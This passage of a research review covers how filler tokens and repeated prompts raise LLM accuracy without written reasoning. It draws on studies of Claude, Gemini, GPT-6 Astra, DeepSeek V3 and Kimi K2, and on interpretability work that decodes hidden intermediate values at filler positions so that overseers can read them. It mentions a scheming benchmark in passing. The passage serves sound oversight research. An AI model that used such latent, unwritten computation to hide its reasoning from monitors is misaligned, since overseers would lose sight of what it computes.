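Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025), in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, tested models with 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters on two sets of multiple-choice questions, MMLU and ARC (Challenge). They added as many as 8,192 copies of a single token, such as a space, a line break or a full stop. The models had to answer immediately, and they took the letter from A to D with the highest score at the last position as the answer.

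The largest gain was 12.4 percentage points, for SmolLM2, the smallest model. The table gives accuracy on ARC, in percent, with spaces as filler.

| Model | No filler | 16 spaces | 64 spaces | 256 spaces | 1,024 spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 42.7 | 48.1 | 53.0 | 52.9 | – |
| Gemma 3 4B | 74.9 | 75.2 | 73.9 | 74.0 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.6 | 79.9 | 80.3 | 81.0 | 71.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 92.2 | 92.2 | 92.2 | 90.4 | 91.9 |
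| Qwen2.5 32B | 95.2 | 95.4 | 95.1 | 95.2 | 94.8 |

Only SmolLM2 and Llama clearly improved. On MMLU, Gemma did worse with spaces than without at every length. Very long filler was harmful. With 2,048 spaces, Llama got 26 percent on ARC, about the same as guessing. Jang and colleagues suggest that models rarely see such long repetitions in training.

Filler worked best just before the final "Answer:". When it came after "Answer:", accuracy dropped sharply, probably because a model tends to predict another space after a long row of them.

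Jang and colleagues argue that the extra positions make up for a small model's limited capacity. But SmolLM2 also had the most room to improve, and its gain could have a simpler cause. For example, a weak model may favour one answer letter whatever the question, and filler that reduced this bias would raise accuracy without any extra work on the question. As evidence of computation, Jang and colleagues show attention maps for a question that Gemma answered correctly only with filler. Some filler positions attended to important words in the question and, in layer 23 of 34, to the correct option. The maps do not show whether the answer depended on this attention.

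They also tested when the effect appears, using OLMo 2, a 13-billion-parameter model whose developers published versions from throughout its training. Adding 64 line breaks as filler lowered its ARC score for most of pretraining. Filler raised the score only in the second stage, the last 5 to 10 percent of pretraining, and only slightly. During instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, the score was consistently about one point higher with filler than without it. Training may have taught the model to use the extra positions, or it may first have had to stop them from disrupting the model's answers.

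### Competition problems and arithmetic

For *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt tested much larger models on 907 maths problems. About 600 came from MATHCOUNTS, an American middle-school competition, and most of the rest from obscure Hungarian competitions. Greenblatt chose less familiar problems because Claude Opus 4.5 had probably memorised many of the answers to well-known ones. It got 80 to 90 percent of those right without reasoning, and did no worse on the harder ones. On the less familiar problems, accuracy fell as difficulty rose. One of them asks how many ways the police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs, and the answer is 7 × 5 × 3 = 105.

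The other dataset consists of 3,000 computer-generated arithmetic problems, each with six to eight whole numbers between −99 and 99. One example is

(77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68))

where // means division rounded down. Five of the six operations form a chain. The product −35 × 23 is −805, dividing by 30 gives −27, multiplying by −68 gives 1,836, subtracting this from −65 gives −1,901, and subtracting that from 133 gives 2,034. Only 77 − −56 = 133 can be done in parallel with the rest. If filler helps with such a problem, it probably does so mainly by making individual steps easier, or by letting the model work on several possible results of a step at once.

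The table gives the accuracy of two Claude models, in percent, with filler that counts from 1 to N.

| N | Opus 4.5, competition | Opus 4, competition | Opus 4.5, arithmetic | Opus 4, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filler | 45.2 | 37.0 | 46.8 | 44.0 |
| 30 | 49.0 | 41.1 | 56.5 | 51.2 |
| 100 | 50.5 | 43.1 | 58.7 | 52.2 |
| 300 | 51.0 | 44.0 | 57.5 | 55.0 |
| 1,000 | 51.5 | 41.2 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
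| 3,000 | 50.2 | 40.6 | – | – |

In each column, counting to 30 produced more than half of the largest gain. These diminishing returns could come from averaging many noisy attempts or from a method that needs only a few dozen extra positions.

Greenblatt used paired tests, which compare results on the same problem with and without filler. If the two conditions had used separate sets of 907 problems, a gap as large as the one between 45.2 and 51.0 percent would occur by chance about 1 time in 75. But Opus 4.5 gets mostly the same problems right in both conditions, so pairing removes most of the noise and lowers that probability to about 1 in 2.4 million.

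The kind of filler mattered little. On the competition problems, Opus 4.5 got 51 percent with a count to 300, 51 percent with 300 words of placeholder Latin, and 50 percent with repeated dots. The repeated dots differ only in position, so the model can benefit from filler even when every filler token is the same.

### Which models gain

Greenblatt then compared a wider range of models. The prompts for the competition problems used either a count to 300 or five copies of the problem, and the arithmetic prompts used either a count to 100 or ten copies of the problem. The table gives the uplift in percentage points for some of these models.

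| Model | Competition accuracy without either (%) | Competition, filler | Competition, repeats | Arithmetic, filler | Arithmetic, repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45 | +5.8 | +6.0 | +11.9 | +13.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37 | +7.0 | +5.3 | +8.2 | +10.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35 | +2.9 | +4.3 | +5.7 | +5.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46–47 | +7.2 | +6.6 | −21.4 | +15.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39 | +6.7 | +7.5 | +13.6 | +17.1 |
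| Qwen3 235B | 32 | +1.1 | +4.2 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27 | +2.1 | +4.0 | +1.2 | +8.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 21 | −0.5 | −0.6 | −1.5 | −2.2 |
| GPT-4o | 19 | −0.8 | −0.1 | −0.8 | −0.7 |

GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 did not benefit from filler or repeats on either dataset. GPT-5.1 was recent, so a late release date isn't enough for a model to benefit. Without reasoning, however, it was no better at the competition problems than the much older GPT-4.1. Models that did well without filler generally gained more from it, but the relationship is loose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, also started at 21 percent, yet repeats raised its score by 5.2 points.

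The oldest model with a measurable gain was Claude 3 Opus, which went from 19.2 to 21.9 percent with repeats. The evidence for that gain is weak, because its p-value was 0.016 and Greenblatt ran the same comparison on 21 models. The evidence for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is much stronger. Greenblatt has no filler results for either model, so we can't tell from these two when models began to benefit from filler itself.

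Repeats usually helped more than filler, especially in weaker models. On the competition problems, Qwen3 gained 4.2 points from repeats but only 1.1 from filler, and the filler gain was not statistically significant. This fits the idea that rereading a question has a benefit of its own. For Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, filler and repeats worked about equally well on these problems, so any separate benefit from rereading must have been small or overlapped with the benefit from filler.

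Jang and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern, with the smallest model gaining most. In Greenblatt's comparison, the weakest models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, did not gain significantly from filler. The two studies may have measured different effects. A bias towards one letter can affect a multiple-choice score, but it can't explain a gain on problems where the model has to produce a number.

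### When reasoning cannot be switched off

Gemini 3 Pro's fall from 53.2 to 31.8 percent on arithmetic with filler may be a result of the testing method. Greenblatt could not switch off reasoning in the two Gemini models, so Greenblatt reached them through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, started the reply for the model, and marked an answer wrong if any reasoning came back with it. If filler made Gemini reason more often, its score would fall even if filler improved the answers it gave without reasoning.

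In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) reports that the Gemini models returned reasoning much more often at some filler and repeat settings, so he left them out of the graphs of accuracy by filler length. Giving them 20 worked examples made them reason much less often, but such an unusual prompt could also lower performance.

Gemini's scores could instead be too high if the model reasoned and OpenRouter did not pass the reasoning on. Greenblatt puts the chance of a significant overestimate for Gemini 3 Pro at a little under 10 percent. The model could produce at most 20 tokens, which left little room for reasoning, and a much higher limit did not change its results substantially. It also did no better than chance, or barely better, on questions that are very hard without reasoning. The Claude results are more reliable because reasoning can be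 switched off in Anthropic's models.

### Changing the instructions

In the standard prompt, Greenblatt told the model that filler would follow "to give you extra space to process the problem before answering". A commenter pointed out that this sentence might itself improve the answers, for example by making the model treat the problem as one it should get right. Greenblatt tested this with Opus 4.5 on the competition problems.

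| Prompt | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No filler | 45.2 |
| Filler announced but not supplied | 45.8 |
| Filler supplied without explanation | 50.4 |
| Filler supplied and described as distractor tokens | 51.1 |
| Filler supplied and described as extra space | 51.1 |

The announcement alone had almost no effect, and the filler worked about as well when the prompt described it as a distraction. These results rule out the commenter's explanation for Opus 4.5. The prompt could still have other effects, because a long stretch of numbers could change how the model responds even without an instruction.

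Another commenter asked what would happen if the filler came before the problem. This would be a useful control, because the model can't work on the problem at positions that come before it.

### The "meta-cognition" reading

Greenblatt described the results as a case of "very basic" meta-cognition. When commenters asked what this meant, Greenblatt said it meant deciding somewhat flexibly what to think about. The filler doesn't specify a calculation, so a model that computes something useful there must select the calculation somehow.

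One commenter thought the model was simply doing more operations in parallel, which did not sound to them like meta-cognition. Greenblatt replied that the model still has to decide what to think about at each token. "Decide" may be too strong a word. Every position uses the same weights, so heuristics can become active at a filler position without a separate process to assign the work.

When reasoning in writing, a model looks back at the strategies it has used and tries a different one. Another commenter suggested that this habit might carry over to the model's internal activations, so that each filler position tries something new and the model gets a small "best-of-N" boost. This resembles the independent-heuristics hypothesis, except that later attempts respond to earlier ones, so depth limits how many can follow one another. If one attempt takes 20 layers, a 60-layer model can fit three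 in sequence, however much filler it gets.

A third commenter suggested that a model has trouble distinguishing several similar facts, such as a = 0.5 and b = 0.5, when they are stored in one vector. Filler positions might hold copies of these facts and so serve partly as extra memory. If so, a model could gain from filler even with no additional heuristics to run.

Greenblatt conceded that the explanation could be something less interesting than flexible choice, and that "meta-cognition" was probably the wrong word. The accuracy figures don't show which explanation is right, because filler would help under any of them. They also don't show whether filler helps with anything other than arithmetic. Both datasets involve a lot of arithmetic, and Greenblatt considered the results fully consistent with a benefit limited to it.

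### Chains of facts and sums of facts

The study of 2-hop and 3-hop questions makes that less likely, because many of its questions mainly require recalling facts. A 2-hop question might be "Which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died?" The model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon. Greenblatt designed the dataset so that always giving the most common answer would be right less than 5 percent of the time. When asked for each fact separately, Opus 4.5 got 99.7 percent right, so its failures on the full questions came from combining the facts.

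The table gives accuracy, in percent, with and without a count to 300.

| Model | Hops | No filler | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 | 46 | 60 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3 | 18 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 17 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

Filler nearly doubled Gemini's score on 3-hop questions and Opus 4's on 2-hop questions, even though each hop depends on the result of the one before. No model did much better than chance on 4-hop questions.

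The count might help with some of these questions. It contains the number 86, so the model could recall radon at that position before it knew that 86 was the number it needed. Once it had found Tesla's age, it would only have to look up the result. The model would then be working on many possible intermediate answers in parallel. But repeating the problem helped about as much as filler and provides no such list of numbers, so this can't be the whole explanation.

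In another experiment, Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 a table for every hop, listing all the possible facts, so the model could follow the chain by matching text instead of recalling anything. With repeats, it got all the 2-hop and 3-hop questions right and more than 75 percent of the 4-hop questions. So it has enough layers for several dependent lookups, at least when the facts are in the prompt. Recalling facts from its weights may be harder because the layers that store them have to come in the right order.

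Greenblatt also asked for sums of separate facts, such as the age at which Rosalind Franklin died plus the number of crusades to the Holy Land. A model can recall these facts in parallel and then add them. Models did better at adding N facts than at following N hops, but by less than Greenblatt had predicted. Greenblatt had expected them to get about half of the five-fact sums right. Filler helped substantially with the sums too.

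Two closely related tasks show how much an extra dependent step can hurt performance. In the easier task, the model adds two numerical facts. In the harder one, it must name the element whose atomic number equals the sum.

| Model | Sum of two facts (%) | Element with that atomic number (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, five copies of the question | 85.7 | 7.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, filler to 300 | 89.0 | 36.0 |

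Gemini already got 86.7 percent of the sums right without filler, so it had little room to improve. Filler helped much more on one of the harder questions, which asks for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Gemini answered correctly 80 percent of the time with filler and 20 percent without. Leo Gao, who expected models to keep struggling to combine facts without written reasoning, had proposed this question as a test in 2023. The result shows that filler can help when the last step depends on the results of earlier ones, though a large gain on one question doesn't measure the average benefit.

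When adding six facts, with a typical total of around 288, Gemini with filler came within 10 of the correct answer on 75 percent of questions. Its errors were often small, which could mean that it combined rough estimates of size, or that it calculated exactly but recalled one of the facts slightly wrong. Its answers also tended to be too low, especially with three or four facts, and Greenblatt suggests that it sometimes left one out.

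Repeating the question could take the place of worked examples, which extra computation doesn't readily explain, and Greenblatt didn't know why it happened. Without worked examples, five copies of the question raised Opus 4.5's accuracy on the easier sums from 64.7 to 84.7 percent. With ten worked examples as well as the repeats, it got 85.7 percent. Worked examples come before the question, so they can't provide extra computation on it. Some of the benefit of repeats, like that of worked examples, may come from making the task clearer.

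### Repeating the whole prompt

In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) tested prompt repetition on seven models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek in February and March 2025, before the release of Claude Opus 4 or Gemini 3 Pro. Sending the prompt twice significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 model-task combinations and never significantly reduced it. Their significance threshold was loose, but if repetition had no effect, we would expect only three or four significant improvements and about as many significant declines.

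A string of full stops of the same length, in place of the second copy, did not improve performance. For these models, the repeated words mattered, not just the extra positions.

Their NameIndex task shows one reason for this. The model reads a list of 50 names and then has to give the 25th. On the first reading, nothing indicates which name it will need, but when the prompt is repeated, the second copy of the list comes after the question. Repetition raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21 to 97 percent. Repetition also helped more when the answer options came before the question than when they came after it. In both cases the model benefits from rereading the text with the question in context, which plain filler can't provide.

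*Asking Again and Again* (2024) found no effect from repeating only the question on three question-answering datasets, including SQuAD and Natural Questions. If a passage comes before the question and is not repeated, the model still processes the passage without access to the question, which may explain the difference.

These results aren't directly comparable with Greenblatt's. Leviathan and colleagues asked the models not to reason, but Greenblatt thinks they didn't require the answer to come first, so some models may have written a few words before it. When the models reasoned step by step, repetition made little difference, improving 5 results, worsening 1 and leaving 22 not significantly changed. Leviathan and colleagues expected this, because written reasoning often starts by restating the question.

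### Base models and ordinary text

Greenblatt's studies all used models that had further training after pretraining. In January 2026, an informal experiment tested whether base models, which have only been pretrained, could learn to use filler to predict ordinary text. The experimenter doubled every token, so that "The quick brown" became "The The quick quick brown brown", and measured only how well the models predicted the real words.

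Without finetuning, doubling the tokens made four base models perform much worse. The experimenter then finetuned them on doubled text, training only a small set of added weights. As a control, the same models were finetuned on the same text without doubling, and their performance stayed steady. The models trained on doubled text adapted to the format but rarely did better than the originals, though a DeepSeek model improved marginally.

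The finetuning may have been too light or too short. Or predicting ordinary text may require little computation that could run in parallel at extra positions. Most words don't depend on a calculation like those in Greenblatt's arithmetic problems, so a benefit on the few that do could be too small to detect in the average.

### Newer models

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (September 2026) reports the newest results, from tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with counting filler on several benchmarks. Astra was told to give its final answer as the first token, and the software reported no hidden reasoning in any of about 71,000 answers. The table gives the change in percentage points, corrected for guessing.

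| Task | Accuracy without filler (%) | Count to 10 | Count to 100 | Count to 500 | Count to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 77.1 | +2.1 | +9.5 | +12.4 | +11.6 |
| Hash | 20.4 | +1.1 | +3.9 | +3.7 | +4.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 89.4 | 0.0 | +3.7 | +3.7 | +2.7 |
| N-hop lookup | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Scheming (numerical answers) | 92.5 | −14.2 | −10.4 | −3.8 | −7.5 |

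The competition problems appear to come from Greenblatt's dataset. Counting to 500 raised Astra's accuracy to about 89.5 percent, cutting its wrong answers by more than half. In Greenblatt's test, filler cut Opus 4.5's wrong answers by about a tenth. Filler therefore still helps on these problems, even as models have become better at answering immediately.

On the scheming questions, however, filler lowered accuracy, by 14 points with a count to 10 and by less with longer counts. Something about the altered prompt seems to have changed Astra's answers. The model probably didn't lose track of the question, because a count to 10 adds very little text. There were only 106 of these questions, but the drops with counts to 10 and 100 are too large to attribute to chance.

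The no-CoT time horizon offers one way to compare such gains with general progress. It is the time a typical person needs for tasks that a model gets right half the time without written reasoning. On Greenblatt's competition problems, repeats lengthened this horizon by about 30 percent, or 0.4 doublings, in models that could use them. Ward, Gould and Woodruff found in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the horizon doubled about every 373 days between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-5.5 in 2026. At that rate, the gain from repeats would equal about five months of progress, although their estimate covers many kinds of task besides maths.

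GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes. The rough estimate for Astra is 15 to 40 minutes. This estimate depends on an assumption about how Astra would do on tasks longer than those in the test suite, because it already answered nearly all the questions in ten of the benchmarks.

Astra is also much better than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at following chains of facts without filler. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (2026) tested both models on newly written questions. One question requires a model to identify the inventor that Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in the surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Astra answered correctly every time and Sol 30 percent of the time. When the question described Belgrade as the capital farthest down the Danube, Astra scored 70 percent and Sol zero. Astra's score fell to 20 percent when the Danube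 was also replaced by a description, the longest river through Einstein's birthplace.

The author suggests that Astra may do so well because it loops, which would give it several chances to retrieve facts stored in its early layers. If Astra does loop, its results with filler may not be typical of ordinary transformers. Greenblatt's studies include some models with published weights and an ordinary layered design, such as DeepSeek V3. *Reading Between the Dots* examines what DeepSeek V3 computes at filler positions.

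## 2026: what models compute at filler positions

Accuracy figures can't show what a model does at filler positions. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt listed studying those positions with interpretability tools among the most interesting next steps. *Reading Between the Dots*, by Kaley Brauer, Claudio Mayrink Verdun and Samuel Marks (July 2026), did this for two large models with published weights, DeepSeek V3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. Both are mixture-of-experts models with about 60 layers.

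### Four tasks with a hidden middle step

Brauer and colleagues chose tasks in which the answer depends on an intermediate value that the prompt doesn't state, so they would know what to look for when searching for the calculation inside the model.

| Task | Example | Intermediate value | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition | The age at which Mozart died plus 93 | 35 | 128 |
| Two-fact addition | The atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 74 and 6 | 80 |
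| Letter position | The last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana | Chandigarh | h |
| System of equations | If bec = 50 and cad = 2bec − 21, what is 2cad − 29? | 79 | 129 |

The additions and the letter questions require the model to recall facts, but the systems of equations don't, because the prompt supplies every number. The prompt also defines some variables that the question doesn't need, so the model has to pick out the right ones.

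Each prompt contained five worked examples, then the question, the filler and the word "Answer:". The table shows percent accuracy without filler and with an amount of filler that worked well.

| Task | DeepSeek V3, no filler | DeepSeek V3, filler | Kimi K2, no filler | Kimi K2, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition | 54 | 72 | – | – |
| Two-fact addition | 21 | 24 | 27 | 36 |
| Letter position | 61 | 70 | 69 | 75 |
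| System of equations | 31 | 61 | 18 | 36 |

Kimi was tested on an easier version of the equations, with smaller constants and no multiplication by 3, so the two models' scores on that task aren't comparable. DeepSeek's gain on two-fact addition is small, but a gain that large would occur by chance about 1 time in 2,000. Adding a count changed 135 of its 1,500 answers from wrong to right and fewer from right to wrong.

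Qwen 3 480B, another large model, improved only on the letter task. DeepSeek V3 itself had gained little on Greenblatt's competition problems and had not improved significantly on the generated arithmetic problems.

Filler nearly doubled DeepSeek's score on the equations but did almost nothing for its arithmetic, even though both tasks consist of calculating with numbers in the prompt. Length may explain some of the difference, since the arithmetic problems have five to seven operations, compared with four in the example above. The order of the prompt may also matter. In the equations task, the prompt specifies which variable to find only after all the definitions, and filler adds positions after that point. Pfau and colleagues designed 2SUM-Transform so that necessary information also comes at the end, and filler helped there too.

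Brauer and colleagues tried putting the filler before the question, a control that a commenter had suggested to Greenblatt, and accuracy did not rise. This counts against the idea that filler helps these models merely by making the prompt look unusual. The result is consistent with the models working on the question at the filler positions, but other experiments from 2026 found effects that persist when filler cannot attend to the question.

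Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well as filler on one-fact addition. Scrambled counting and a scrambled alphabet also helped, but accuracy was about 10 points lower than with the ordered versions. Brauer and colleagues infer that the filler's content doesn't matter as long as it isn't disruptive. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* tested 13 models on three other tasks and found that the benefit depended on the choice of filler tokens, in ways that differed between models.

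The researchers also tested Kimi K2.5, a successor to Kimi K2 that Moonshot trained to reason in writing. With its written reasoning suppressed, filler raised its accuracy from 39 to 48 percent on two-fact addition and from 31 to 46 percent on the equations. When asked to write the filler itself before answering, it followed the format in 71 percent of attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy on the equations rose from 28.7 percent without filler to 39.2 percent with 25 dots and 45.8 percent with a count to 25.

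### Attention from question to filler to answer

Attention weights are preliminary evidence of how a model might use the added positions. Without filler, the answer position in DeepSeek V3 gives 70 to 90 percent of its attention to the instructions and worked examples. Its attention to the question peaks at 15.8 percent, in layer 40.

With filler, attention to the question at that layer drops to 3 or 4 percent. The filler gets 13 percent if there are 10 tokens and 18 percent if there are 100. The filler positions give 5 to 12 percent of their attention to the question in the middle layers, and later filler positions give about 20 percent of theirs to earlier ones. So information from the question seems to reach the answer mainly through the filler.

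Attention weights alone are weak evidence that a position contributes to the answer. The weights must add up to one, and models often put the surplus on positions that carry no useful information, called attention sinks. To find out whether the filler positions are attention sinks, Brauer and colleagues had to examine what the vectors at those positions contain and whether the answer depends on them.

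### Reading the vectors with the logit lens

They read the vectors with the logit lens, which Bharadwaj had used to turn vectors from earlier layers into rankings of tokens. The method comes from *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 post about GPT-2 by the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist.

Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, give the example of a prompt about the location of the Eiffel Tower. At layer 20, the lens applied to the vector at "Tower" ranks "France" first and "Paris" third, even though the model doesn't have to name the city until later in the sentence. They warn that the lens is approximate. Later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first in the middle of the network, and information the model later uses may never reach the top of the ranking.

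The logit lens is least reliable in early layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) shows an example from GPT-Neo-2.7B in which the lens gives no interpretable predictions before layer 21. This is probably because the lens decodes every layer as if it encoded information the same way the final layer does.

For two-fact addition, Brauer and colleagues recorded the highest-ranked number at each layer and position and checked how often it exactly matched one of the two atomic numbers or their sum. The table shows where each value was easiest to read in DeepSeek V3, for correctly answered questions with ten dots.

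| Value | Position | Layer | Questions on which it was the top number (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First atomic number | The label "Filler:" before the dots | 50 | 78.7 |
| Second atomic number | One of the dots | 51 | 57.8 |
| Sum | The answer position | 59 | 88.5 |

The first atomic number was easiest to read at the start of the filler, the second further along, and their sum in the last layers just before the answer. Both atomic numbers were easiest to read at nearly the same depth, as we would expect if the model retrieved them in parallel and then added them. However, the layer where a number is easiest to read may not be the layer where the model retrieved it.

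Without filler, the model has only the end of the question and the answer position to work with. The sum was still easy to read at the answer position when the model answered correctly, but the two atomic numbers were fainter and not clearly separated. That fits a commenter's suggestion to Greenblatt that filler serves partly as extra memory.

Brauer and colleagues had analysed copies of the models compressed to 4 bits per weight to fit on the available hardware. As one check on these readings, they repeated the DeepSeek analysis with the model at its original precision. The three values were about as easy to read as before, and only the peak for the second atomic number had moved, by four positions.

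The other check used the Jacobian lens, introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The lens measures how a small change to a vector at a given layer affects the tokens the model predicts at that position and later ones, averaged over many texts. This corrects for differences in how layers encode information. All three peaks were in the same places as with the logit lens, and the percentages differed by at most two percentage points.

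### Wrong answers

When DeepSeek V3 got a two-fact addition wrong, both atomic numbers were still readable, but the sum was missing. The filler positions are more informative than the answer position, where a model about to output a wrong number won't have the right one at the top of its last layers. Combining the readings from all filler positions, Brauer and colleagues found the sum among the top two numbers on 21.7 percent of the questions that DeepSeek answered correctly and 2.0 percent of those it got wrong. For Kimi K2 the figures were 11.2 and 0.7 percent.

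The two atomic numbers were easier to find when the answer was wrong. In DeepSeek, they ranked in the top two places for 55 percent of wrong answers and 34 percent of right ones, probably because the sum wasn't taking one of those places. So when these models fail at two-fact addition, they have usually recalled both numbers but not added them.

The models failed differently on the letter questions about capital cities. The right city was among the top two words for 58 percent of DeepSeek's correct answers and 48 percent of its wrong ones, and the drop was larger for Kimi. When they answered wrong, the models sometimes seem not to have recalled the city.

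### Transplanting the cache

A number can be present in a vector without affecting the answer. Activation patching tests for an effect by changing the vector. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter reruns the Colosseum prompt but replaces one internal vector with the vector from the same layer and position in the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now answers "Paris", that vector was enough to carry the difference between the two prompts. If it still answers "Rome", the relevant information was somewhere else.

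Brauer and colleagues patched the key-value cache, through which the answer position reads earlier positions. They used pairs of questions that each add the same number to a different fact. For example, one question might ask for Mozart's age at death plus 93, which is 128, and the other for the atomic number of silicon plus 93, which is 107. They would run both questions, then copy the stored keys and values at the filler positions from the silicon run into the Mozart run, leaving everything else the same, including the question about Mozart. If the answer depends on a fact stored in the filler, the model's answer should move towards 107.

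With 100 dots, copying the filler raised the other question's answer from about 96th place in the model's ranking of next tokens to about 11th, on average over 500 pairs. The model gave that answer as its top choice in only 13 percent of pairs, but the 500 pairs included some questions that it couldn't answer even without the copying. The rate was 22 percent when the copied filler came from a correct run and the receiving run had been wrong.

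A similar experiment on the equations tested values that the model had to calculate. Brauer and colleagues used 409 pairs of questions with the same arithmetic but different values for the middle variable. After the transplant, the answer based on the other value rose from 236th place to 15th. The model changed its answer in 35 percent of pairs but gave the other question's answer in only 6 percent, so most of the changed answers matched neither question.

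Full swaps may be rare because the transplant leaves the question intact. The answer position can still attend to the original question, and the original fact may also be stored at the question's positions. The model then has two conflicting sources, so it would be more surprising if its answer always followed the transplanted filler.

The most precise experiment tested whether the position of each fact matters. Brauer and colleagues used pairs of two-fact additions that shared one element, such as tungsten plus carbon and iron plus carbon. The 50 dots and the surrounding labels made up 53 filler positions. The researchers marked the 12 positions where the first atomic number had appeared in the logit lens in more than 15 percent of examples, and the 16 where the second had appeared that often. Some positions counted for both. They then transplanted either only the marked positions or only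 the others.

| Fact that differed | Positions transplanted | Places gained by the other answer | Full swaps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | All 53 | 70 | 7.4 |
| First | 12 where the lens found it | 65 | 4.4 |
| First | The other 41 | 12 | 0.0 |
| Second | All 53 | 58 | 2.8 |
| Second | 16 where the lens found it | 49 | 1.1 |
| Second | The other 37 | 12 | 0.2 |

Twelve positions therefore produced 93 percent of the shift for the first fact, while the other 41 had little effect. This is stronger evidence than the lens readings or the transplants of the whole filler region, because it shows that the positions where the lens found a fact are also the ones through which that fact affects the answer. It also rules out the filler being only an attention sink, since a sink would carry nothing specific to one question.

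This is close to the test a commenter proposed for GPT-4 in 2023. Sachan's objection to that test still applies, because a model could rely on filler positions for work it would otherwise do elsewhere.

### Decoding the filler without knowing the answer

In all these experiments, the researchers knew which numbers to look for. Someone checking what a model is doing usually doesn't, and a row of dots doesn't show what the model is computing. Brauer and colleagues therefore built a decoding pipeline that starts from the internal vectors alone, with no labelled examples or training.

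The pipeline applies the logit lens at every filler position in the second half of the network. Some tokens, such as punctuation, rank highly whatever the question is. To remove them, the pipeline subtracts each token's average probability over all the questions at that layer and position. It then adds up the remaining scores across all the layers and positions and keeps the 50 tokens with the highest totals. Another language model, the judge, gets this list without the question or the answer and guesses which numbers or names the first model was working with.

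One such list began with the Chinese word for boron and also contained "Neptune", "93", "5", "Np", "Californ" and "uranium". Boron is element 5 and neptunium (Np) is element 93. These numbers add up to 98, the atomic number of californium. If "Californ" stands for californium, the model had linked the sum to an element's name, which the task didn't ask for.

The table shows how often the pipeline found the intermediate value in questions that the model answered correctly. In the direct figures, a success means the value was among the top two numbers or words. For two-fact addition, both atomic numbers had to be among them. The judges, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6, also had two guesses.

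| Task | Model | Direct (%) | Haiku (%) | Sonnet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition | DeepSeek V3 | 84.8 | 89.3 | 94.3 |
| Two-fact addition | DeepSeek V3 | 35.2 | 51.1 | 82.3 |
| Two-fact addition | Kimi K2 | 74.1 | 75.7 | 90.0 |
| Letter position | DeepSeek V3 | 66.9 | 85.9 | 92.7 |
| Letter position | Kimi K2 | 62.4 | 83.9 | 90.2 |
| System of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 82.1 | 82.6 | 82.6 |

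The pipeline with the best judge recovered the value 82 to 94 percent of the time. When Brauer and colleagues gave the judge a list from a different question, its success rate fell to about 1 percent, so the judge wasn't just guessing likely values for the task.

The judge raised the success rate most on DeepSeek's two-fact additions, where the rate more than doubled. Brauer and colleagues ran two further controls to test how the judge did this. In one, they removed everything except the numbers from the list. In the other, they kept the words but replaced the two correct atomic numbers with random ones.

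| What Sonnet received | DeepSeek V3 (%) | Kimi K2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The full list | 82.3 | 90.0 |
| Only the numbers | 36.4 | 73.1 |
| The words, with the correct numbers replaced | 39.2 | 28.2 |

Sonnet needed both the numbers and the words to do well. Brauer and colleagues conclude that it used the element names to choose among numbers in the list and did not produce the numbers itself. That seems right for most cases, but Sonnet still gave both atomic numbers 39 percent of the time after the researchers had removed them from DeepSeek's lists, presumably by recalling them from its own knowledge.

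The question contains the names of the elements, so finding "boron" at a filler position shows that information from the question reached it, not that the model had retrieved boron's atomic number, 5. For two-fact addition, the direct figures are therefore better evidence of computation. DeepSeek's 35 percent is low partly because the test counts only the top two numbers. If the top ten count, both atomic numbers appear 76.5 percent of the time.

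The equations avoid this problem. Their variables have nonsense names and their numbers are random, so the judge had no clues to use and added almost nothing. The value of the middle variable was still among the top two numbers 82 percent of the time, and the model could only have got it by calculating.

When the filler consisted of numbers, the averaging step removed some of the digits that the judge needed. When the filler was a count to 10, Haiku's success rate within ten guesses on DeepSeek's two-fact additions was 79 percent with the step and 91 percent without it.

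### One calculation spread over many positions

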